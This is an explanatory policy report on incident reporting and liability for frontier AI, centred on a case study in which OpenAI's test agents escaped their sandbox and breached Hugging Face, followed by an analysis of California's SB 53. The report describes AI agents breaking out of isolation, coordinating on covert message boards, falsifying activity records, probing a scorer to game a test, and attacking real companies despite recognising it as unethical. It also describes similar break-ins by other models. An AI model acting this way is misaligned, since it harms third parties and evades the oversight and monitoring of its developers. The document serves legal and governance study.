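# Incident Reporting and Legal Liability for Frontier AI, with Special Attention to Cyberattacks

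## Reporting duties, liability rules and why cyber harm tests both

The law uses reporting duties and liability rules to deal with dangerous technology. A reporting duty requires a company to tell a public authority when something has gone wrong or might go wrong. A liability rule determines who pays for the damage. Airlines, drug makers and nuclear plants have been subject to both for decades. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe are now adapting them to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and to the frontier developers that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. US state laws define frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

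The first argument for reporting is that developers know more about their models than outsiders do. They run the tests, keep the logs, and often use a model internally well before anyone outside can see it. An early paper, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), argues that reducing the risks of frontier systems requires up-to-date and reliable information, and that the organisations building the systems have a great deal of it. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) points out that many risks depend on context and may appear only once people are using a model, so a regulator cannot rely on pre-release tests alone.

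The case for liability is that whoever creates a risk should pay for the damage it causes, since otherwise the cost falls on third parties who had no say in the risk. A company that expects to pay also has a reason to prevent the damage.

### Harm, near misses and dangerous capabilities

A developer may have to report harm that has happened, a near miss, or a dangerous capability. These reports differ a good deal in what a government learns and what the developer gives up.

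If a model helps someone steal a hospital's patient records, the government can learn from a report of the harm who suffered, how the theft worked and whether other hospitals should be on their guard. The report comes too late to protect the first victim. For the developer, it is also close to an admission of fault, which regulators can punish and victims can use in court. The paperwork is a smaller burden than this legal risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that companies bear a reporting cost only when an adverse event occurs, and that a state can require less documentation when the event is minor.

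There is some evidence that reporting duties change behaviour. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), which reviews nine American industries, cites a 2023 study by Kesari of laws that require companies to report cyber incidents to state attorneys general. Those laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. The reason is less certain, but firms may have taken more care because they knew they would have to disclose incidents.

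A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a borderline case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. Testers had given a model a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. When the copy would not load, the model used the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 unfinished visa applications during May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had stayed secure. The applications probably would not have seriously hurt anyone, so this is a near miss only in a loose sense, but the same behavior with a payment form or a water plant's control panel would clearly qualify.

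Governments can learn from near misses where safeguards are weak while the weaknesses are still easy to fix. Near misses are also far more common than harmful incidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow similar proportions, but if they do, a duty to report only actual harm misses most of the evidence. A developer that must report near misses has no victim to compensate, but it has to spend staff time on many more reports, accept some embarrassment and judge in each case what "could have" happened. Safety researchers broadly agree that a company or worker who voluntarily reports a near miss should not be punished for it.

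In a capability disclosure, a developer tells a government or the public that its model can do something dangerous, whether or not anything has gone wrong. For example, a developer might find that its new model can break into a power grid's control systems. Early notice gives the grid's operators time to repair their defences before an attack, which a report of harm cannot do. But the developer has to reveal commercially valuable facts about an unreleased product, and may prompt restrictions on a model that has hurt nobody. Because the evidence is a test result, people can also dispute what it implies outside the test.

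In the United States this is the least settled of the three. According to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, as of mid-September 2026 there was no broad federal duty to disclose alarming new capabilities unless they had already led to concrete harm. A House bill of June 2026, covered in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, would put capabilities that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure on the same reporting list as actual incidents. Industry tends to prefer two separate channels. Slides from a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), present "capabilities of concern" as a subject for continuous, two-way exchange through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry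 body, and incident reporting as a formal notice to an authority after a qualifying event. They also advise against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger reporting obligations. That advice serves developers' interests, but it may still be right, since a company that expects legal consequences from a conversation will say less in it.

### Who pays, and who can make them pay

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. If a shopkeeper leaves spilt oil on the floor all afternoon and a customer slips on it, he owes her damages. He would owe nothing if he had mopped promptly and she had slipped anyway. Strict liability applies even when reasonable care was taken. In many American states, a dog's owner pays for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone and was on a lead. Product liability is a manufacturer's liability for harm caused by a defective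 product. If the handle comes off a new kettle and the water scalds the buyer, she can claim against the manufacturer. She typically has to show that the kettle was defective, but in many legal systems she doesn't have to show that anyone at the factory was careless.

Each of these liability rules is difficult to apply to a frontier model. Reasonable care is hard to define when the industry is a few years old and its safety practices change every few months. Strict liability does not require such a standard, but it may hold a developer liable for harm that no precaution would have prevented. Product liability depends on whether a model is a "product" and on what counts as a defect in something that nobody designed line by line.

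Liability depends on who brings the case as well as on the rule. A public authority can seek a penalty for a broken rule even if there is no victim, and the money goes to the state. A victim who sues for compensation must prove that the defendant caused a loss. A driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist can face both a fine from the state and a claim for the cyclist's broken leg. Similarly, a state might fine a developer for failing to file a report even if nobody was harmed. If a model has broken into a company's servers, the company gets nothing from such a fine and must bring its own case.

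Liability can also discourage reporting, because people who might be sued know that a report can be used as evidence. Wei and Heim find that individuals and companies commonly cite legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top factors in deciding whether to report. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not order the reports to be disclosed. Fear of liability also leads some firms to keep fewer records.

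American aviation largely separates incident reporting from punishment. Its voluntary reporting system has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs the system and removes identifying details, and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, cannot use the reports to punish anyone, with certain exceptions. A copy of the scheme for railways attracted only 23 of 800 companies. Wei and Heim think it is unclear whether AI developers would behave like the airlines, because developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details. That caution seems right, and it leaves lawmakers with an awkward choice between a system designed to learn from incidents and one designed to assign blame for them.

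### What is particular about cyber harm

Most of the examples so far involve physical harm, such as a scald, a bite or a broken leg. The same rules fit cyberattacks less well.

A model that finds software flaws is useful both to defenders, who want to repair them, and to attackers, who want to use them to break in. Both do the same work until they find a flaw, so a disclosure that a model is very good at finding them describes both a security product and a weapon. It is also hard to call a developer careless merely for building such a model, so the argument has to focus on whom the developer gave access and what safeguards it put in place.

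Attackers are also hard to find and reach. Someone in one country can rent servers in another and use them to break into a company in a third. Working out who did it may take months and yield only a probable answer. A lawsuit needs a named defendant whom a court can reach, and victims who cannot find the attacker will look to the model's developer, which can be found and has money. The same uncertainty complicates reporting deadlines, because a developer may have to file before it understands what happened. Wei and Heim suggest a phased duty for severe incidents, with a short notice soon after discovery and the details later.

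Sometimes the developer will not know about the attack either. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that AI models anyone can download and run at home could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from device to device. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, regard this as more worrying than frontier developers' own accidents. Such an attack leaves no logs at any frontier developer, and a reporting duty on those developers would not cover it.

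Losses from cyberattacks are often financial or informational. A company might lose a week's sales and bear the cost of rebuilding its network, while its customers lose control of their medical records. Rules written around death and injury can fail to cover these losses. The US state laws define a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. A serious break-in can fall far short of both thresholds. In negligence cases, civil courts also often refuse compensation for purely financial loss.

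Publishing how an attacker got into a system may show the next attacker how to do it, whereas a report on how an aircraft nearly crashed helps other airlines and gives little to anyone who wants planes to crash. Wei and Heim describe a tension between safety, where sharing information about hazards is critical to learning, and security, where sharing information about vulnerabilities carries risks. They add that engineers can often patch a security flaw, but a fault in a model's behaviour might not be as easy to fix. Reporting a flaw confidentially and publishing it after the repair works tolerably for ordinary software, but less well if the flaw is never fully repaired.

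### Misuse and unprompted attack

The cases include two recurring situations that the law treats very differently. In misuse, a person directs a model to attack someone. In an unprompted attack, a model attacks a third party without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did when they breached the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

Misuse of an AI system involves, at least in principle, a human wrongdoer whom prosecutors can charge under ordinary computer-crime law. The developer is in roughly the position of a toolmaker. The dispute will be about whether the developer should have expected this use, and whether it should have noticed and stopped it.

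Criminal law usually requires intent or something close to it, and in an unprompted attack there may be nobody who intended the harm. CNA reports that prosecutors could argue that the company recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct. The developer was also probably running the model itself, which makes it more like a dog's owner than a toolmaker. If the attack began in an internal test, the developer may be the only party that knows where it came from, so the argument for a reporting duty is strongest here.

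The line between attacks a person requests and unprompted attacks is not always clear. In a test of hacking skill, a person asks the model to attack a practice target, and the model may go on to attack a real one. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Those attacks count as unprompted because nobody had directed the models at those companies. An AI-driven worm is harder to classify because a criminal releases it deliberately but the model picks the victims.

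### What counts as an "AI incident"

A law requiring incident reports needs a definition of "incident", and there is no agreed one. The main proposed definitions differ, particularly on near misses.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from press reports, opened in November 2020. Two years later, its editors had a backlog of worrying reports in which no harm had yet occurred. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed two tiers. An incident is "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". An issue is an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. They took the idea partly from software security, where a public catalogue lists a flaw in a web server separately from any data leak through it. When researchers showed that small changes to street signs could fool image-recognition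 software, the database did not count this as an incident because nobody had exploited the weakness.

McGregor and his co-authors also saw a legal use for the lower tier. If a country punishes companies for hiding incidents, a company could first disclose a problem as an issue, perhaps in return for a waiver of penalties, and argue later about whether it was an incident.

Unlike the database, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm before it calls an event an incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) classifies events that could plausibly lead to harm, including near misses, as "hazards". A model that breaks into a company's network and leaves without doing damage is therefore an incident for the database but only a hazard for the OECD. The OECD's definition is otherwise broad and well suited to cyberattacks. It counts financial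 loss as harm to property, and it covers deliberate misuse, malfunction and events that arise when several AI agents interact.

Statutes tend to define incidents more narrowly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares them and finds that legislators define a severe category of incident but not "incident" itself. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" mainly covers harm that has already happened. California's "critical safety incident", which New York adopted, also covers one narrow kind of event before any harm occurs, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A wider definition would catch more early warnings but create more work for companies and the officials who must read the reports.

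Any statistics also depend on this choice. The monitor described in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* finds events in news articles, so it misses any attack that no journalist hears about. A rising count may reflect more harm per use, more use, or more willingness to report, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Separating these explanations takes mandatory reporting and a measure of use. California has both for self-driving cars, since it requires companies that test them to report every collision and has figures for the miles driven, which together give a collision rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses those records as a benchmark. The AI Incident Database had 75 self-driving incidents over more than ten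 years, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. AI-driven cyberattacks have no measure of use equivalent to miles driven, and it is not obvious how to count repeats. Anthropic's 20 visa applications could be 20 incidents or one incident with 19 "variants", the term McGregor and his co-authors coined for recurrences with the same cause.

What companies report depends on where the law sets the threshold. Some American states used to exempt encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and according to Wei and Heim, companies did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The Hugging Face breach exposed a similar gap. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold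 for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI did notify the authorities in the EU.

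## The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Hugging Face runs a website where researchers and companies share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a command line. The attack was unprompted and happened while the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill that OpenAI was running internally.

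Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to break in and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards because a model that refuses to hack would score badly regardless of its ability. OpenAI relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

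Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack. It published a technical report on 26 August 2026. The main outside check on that report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote it with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

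### Warnings before the attack

On 20 April, during a training run, an agent wrote a file to an internal server that supplied software packages to the sandboxes, the first known case of an agent doing so. On 12 May, during training, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on the server asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and wrote their own, and agents that were mostly supposed to work alone came to use the server as a message board.

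By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet without permission, found Hugging Face users' login tokens exposed online, and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July breach, which happened more than six weeks later.

An internal OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights on that server the day before and kept them until 4 July, when their traffic crashed the server.

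A second alert on 5 July led responders to discover how far the agents had got. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. The company already had this information, because one team had seen the board in May and responders had seen it again in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing and failing to act on several warning signs. OpenAI published a technical report and a blog post on the same day. The report says early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the blog post says they "should have", which is more useful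 to a lawyer arguing negligence.

### The attack

On 7 July OpenAI began a new set of ExploitGym runs with tens of thousands of agents. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI used only internally and had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers. The agents left the sandbox by exploiting previously unknown flaws in software connected to it. About 7% of the agents METR studied falsified parts of their activity records.

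OpenAI had wiped the old message board when it rebuilt the server, but by the evening of 8 July the agents had a new one. Over the next five days, roughly 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared discoveries, divided up work and took orders from a few agents that acted as coordinators.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early the next morning an agent extracted secret data from a Hugging Face server, and by the afternoon another was running its own commands there. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in, and about 700 eventually took part. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single process to holding administrator-level access in several clusters of machines.

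By OpenAI's count, the agents compromised 41 server processes and copied four private code repositories. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging system, and a large private file from a user's account. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets that its users download. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

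The attack slowed at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an external process probably killed them but does not know what it was. OpenAI had not yet discovered the attack, so the stoppage was probably luck. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Who found out, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. On 16 July, the company announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company did not know whose model was responsible. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish defenders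 from attackers. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later an alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI's own research systems, where agents had since gained administrator access to a cluster. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. It asked Hugging Face to replace them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two because an attacker had taken them. The companies realised on 20 July that they were probably looking at the same incident, and OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

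| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew at the time | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents use a message board and reach the internet | An internal OpenAI team | August |
| 27 June | First security alert; the test continues | OpenAI's on-call responders | August |
| 5 July | Second alert; OpenAI finds its package server compromised | OpenAI's responders; JFrog learns of the flaw on 6 July | August |
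| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 16 July, without the attacker's identity |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI | August |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach | OpenAI and Hugging Face | 21 July |

The public therefore heard about the breach itself quickly. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the two companies' announcements came five days apart. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, though it was unclear whether his company would withdraw its complaint to the police. The warnings of May and June took much longer to come out. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, three days after OpenAI's announcement, Helen Toner of Georgetown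 University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was among those calling for far more detail. OpenAI's full technical report came out almost five weeks after those calls.

OpenAI's first statement also made its detection of the attack look better than it was. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own systems six days before that alert. The statement also called the main model "pre-release", which suggested that OpenAI planned to release it. A week later, OpenAI corrected this, saying the model was an internal prototype that it had never intended to release.

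Published accounts give different starting dates for the incident because they count different events. The first stray file dates from April, the first message from May, the first post on the July message board from 8 July, and the entry into Hugging Face from 11 July. A conflict over when the package server was rebuilt is harder to explain. According to OpenAI's technical report, the rebuilt server was running on 6 July, but the timeline in its blog post lists the rebuild under 8 July. METR also gives 6 July, which fits better with tests resuming on 7 July.

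Any law with a reporting deadline has to define when the time starts to run. If it runs from when a developer learns that its model has harmed someone else, OpenAI's began on 20 July, and the company went public within about a day. If it runs from when staff first see agents getting around the limits set for them, it began in late May, and OpenAI was many weeks late.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

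Early and later accounts disagree about what the agents were trying to do. In July OpenAI said that they had broken in to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database, and Fortune (2026) described them as looking for answers. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer, the program that marks the test. Both the early and later accounts rely on the reasoning that the models write out as they work, which is useful evidence of motive but may be incomplete.

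The order of events supports METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. They could work out the correct flag for any task, so they had little need to steal it. However, they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness.

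For many tasks, exploiting the intended weakness did not work. None of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents with these tasks tried to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they hoped that private data on Hugging Face would contain clues. But OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

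By August OpenAI was giving both motives. It still called looking up solutions online a primary driver, but added that in many cases agents kept attacking after they had the correct flag because of their reasoning about the scorer. Both can be true if agents first went to Hugging Face to look for solutions and then continued the attack because of the scorer. On the evidence so far, "stealing the answers" is a poor description of the attack at its height.

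METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined because they expected it to help the group. The records contradict Fortune's late-July report that the models were not explicitly hacking Hugging Face and may not even have considered their work cheating. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Whether a court would treat any of this as intent depends on computer-crime law.

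### What the outside inquiry could not examine

The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the records they read came from the last week of that period, and they saw only one agent's transcript from before the package server was wiped on 6 July. The period excluded late May, when an OpenAI team first noticed the problem, and 19 July, when agents took over part of OpenAI's own network.

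The agreement also excluded from METR's review the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. METR could describe what the agents did but not judge why the company failed to stop them. This is the more serious gap for liability, because negligence depends on the company's conduct. For example, OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be right, but METR had no mandate to check it.

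Even within these limits, the investigators depended on OpenAI. They could request data but not search the company's systems, and they could not run the main model, to which OpenAI had restricted access. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. It withheld some details of how it had trained the model and limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes a redaction.

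The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the model made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

METR disclosed that it took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

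OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the investigators back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data, and for giving them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. It is a good precedent for voluntary access, but an investigator with legal powers would have chosen the dates and asked about the decision of 27 June. METR had argued for more in July, when, according to The Decoder, it wanted independent researchers to lead inquiries into the most serious incidents, or at least to review them.

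The August reports left several questions unanswered. OpenAI did not explain why its on-call staff let the June test continue or why the May warning never reached the people running the July response, saying only that it was still reviewing these processes. METR had not been allowed to assess whether agents used the same message board to attack anyone else, or whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI says the behaviour arose because training sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing the systems around them, but no outsider has verified this.

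### Other outside systems that models reached in 2026

The agents also reached other organisations during the attack. On 28 July, about two weeks after the events, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. In August it named one of the services as Modal, a cloud computing company. Agents had taken over an application that a customer was running on Modal and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal said that its own platform was not compromised.

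OpenAI refers to another of the companies only as Organization 1. The agents used a customer's account there to store attack tools and stolen data. On 13 July they added a malicious RubyGem, a package of Ruby code, and used it against OpenAI's own package server. OpenAI disclosed this six weeks later, in its August report, and said it had found no harm to Organization 1 beyond the use of the account.

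OpenAI was slower to disclose what its agents did to a German wiki. On 7 September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that a swarm of the agents had hijacked the site earlier in the year to use as a message board, and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. According to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), the agents posted more than 18,000 messages on the site, a programming wiki called DseWiki. An AI system wrote that summary, so the number needs confirmation. In July, OpenAI had said that it knew of no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face breach. The wiki hijacking does not necessarily contradict that statement, but it shows how much a company can leave out when it decides for itself which incidents are serious enough to mention.

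Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its Claude models on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the badly configured tests behind them went back to April, so Anthropic disclosed the earliest break-in about three months or more after it happened. One model had also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic took even longer to disclose the State Department visa applications, the first of which was made about five months before the disclosure.

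## California's SB 53 and the matching laws in New York and Illinois

California's first bill on frontier models, SB 1047, was stricter than the law the state eventually passed. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties. A late version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut their models down, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws.

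Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom opposing the bill and called the dangers it was meant to address "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI's leaders also opposed it. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his veto message, in which he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

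Newsom then asked a group of researchers for advice, which they published in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Wiener wrote a second bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 kept the first bill's focus on large models, even though Newsom had criticised that focus. It also kept incident reporting, but gave developers 15 days to report instead of 72 hours. It dropped the annual audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

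The provisions that remained are mostly a way for the state to collect information. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), explains that developers hold most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions, and uses what it learns to decide which rules to write later. If that is the purpose, the law succeeds only if the state learns about important incidents. The Hugging Face breach was the first big test, and California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it.

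### What SB 53 requires

Every frontier developer must report incidents, regardless of revenue. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as "large" and have further duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing in August, incorrectly presents the $500 million test as a condition for the whole law.

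SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Compromised weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a death or bodily injury results. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy.
- **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** A developer loses control of a frontier model, and a death or bodily injury results.
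- **Deception.** A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Besides the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the definition of catastrophic risk requires the model to have given expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) excludes some risks, including harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

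A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Under the statute's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but does not have to. Members of the public can also file reports, so somebody at Hugging Face could have told Cal OES about the breach.

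The public cannot obtain these reports under California's public records law. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report of anonymised, aggregate information, which should give outsiders the first official indication of how much developers are reporting.

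Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are due every three months by default, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, though a developer can choose another reasonable schedule.

A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in the "large" category. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but don't face this penalty if they fail to do so. The penalty also applies when a large developer violates its own published safety framework. If OpenAI's handling of the warnings in May and June departed from its framework, it could therefore have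 violated SB 53 even if it didn't owe the state a report.

### The Hugging Face breach, category by category

The breach does not fit the category for compromised weights. The agents took private code and credentials, and even if they had copied a frontier model's weights, the breach would not qualify because it caused no death or injury.

The catastrophe category doesn't apply because the known damage is too small. The category does cover cyberattacks that models carry out without meaningful human oversight, but the known losses are stolen data, replaced credentials and time spent investigating. No published account puts the damage near $1 billion.

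"Loss of control" describes the breach better than any other phrase in SB 53, but the law does not count the breach as a reportable incident because nobody was hurt. If a model escaped, disabled a supermarket chain's systems for a month and cost the company $900 million, its developer would not have to report the incident to California unless someone was injured or the model had also deceived the developer.

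The remaining category is deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), examined it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found every part of it open to argument.

The incident counts under this definition only if a model used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. In July, the public evidence for this was thin. The agents had broken out and tried to cheat on a test, but a program can try every available route to a goal without hiding anything. The evidence became much stronger in August, when METR found that some agents had falsified their activity records. OpenAI could still argue that the agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, so they may have falsified the records to fool the test and not the security staff. No court has decided whether fooling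 a test counts as subverting a developer's "monitoring."

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion is narrower than press accounts suggest. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described reportable incidents in similar terms, but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking of practice targets, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company. An April episode with Anthropic's Mythos model, which KQED also describes, better illustrates what the exclusion might cover. A researcher challenged an early version of the model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. It did, then went further and built a route to the wider internet. A sensible reading would exclude any deception the model needed for the escape, since the researcher had asked for an escape,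 but not deception it used afterwards.

The hardest condition to meet is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider the breach quite remote from an event that kills dozens of people or destroys a billion dollars' worth of property. They also point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the potential consequences of its actions, so greater ability alone is a poor test of whether the condition is met.

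There is also a reasonable case that the breach showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The statute lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and the breach involved both. It also showed that hundreds of agents would join an attack they had recognised as unethical, which is surely relevant to how a much worse attack might unfold. But SB 53 does not define "materially increased" or set a baseline for measuring the increase. The developer first judges its own conduct, with advice from its own lawyers, so close calls will probably tend to go unreported.

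### Cal OES's answer

At a hearing of two Assembly committees on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The public learned about the falsified records 16 days later, when OpenAI and METR published their reports. Those records bear directly on the only category that might have applied.

The hearing's background paper left out the deception category, describing reportable incidents as those resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. If the legislature's own briefing omits it, developers may well overlook it too. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

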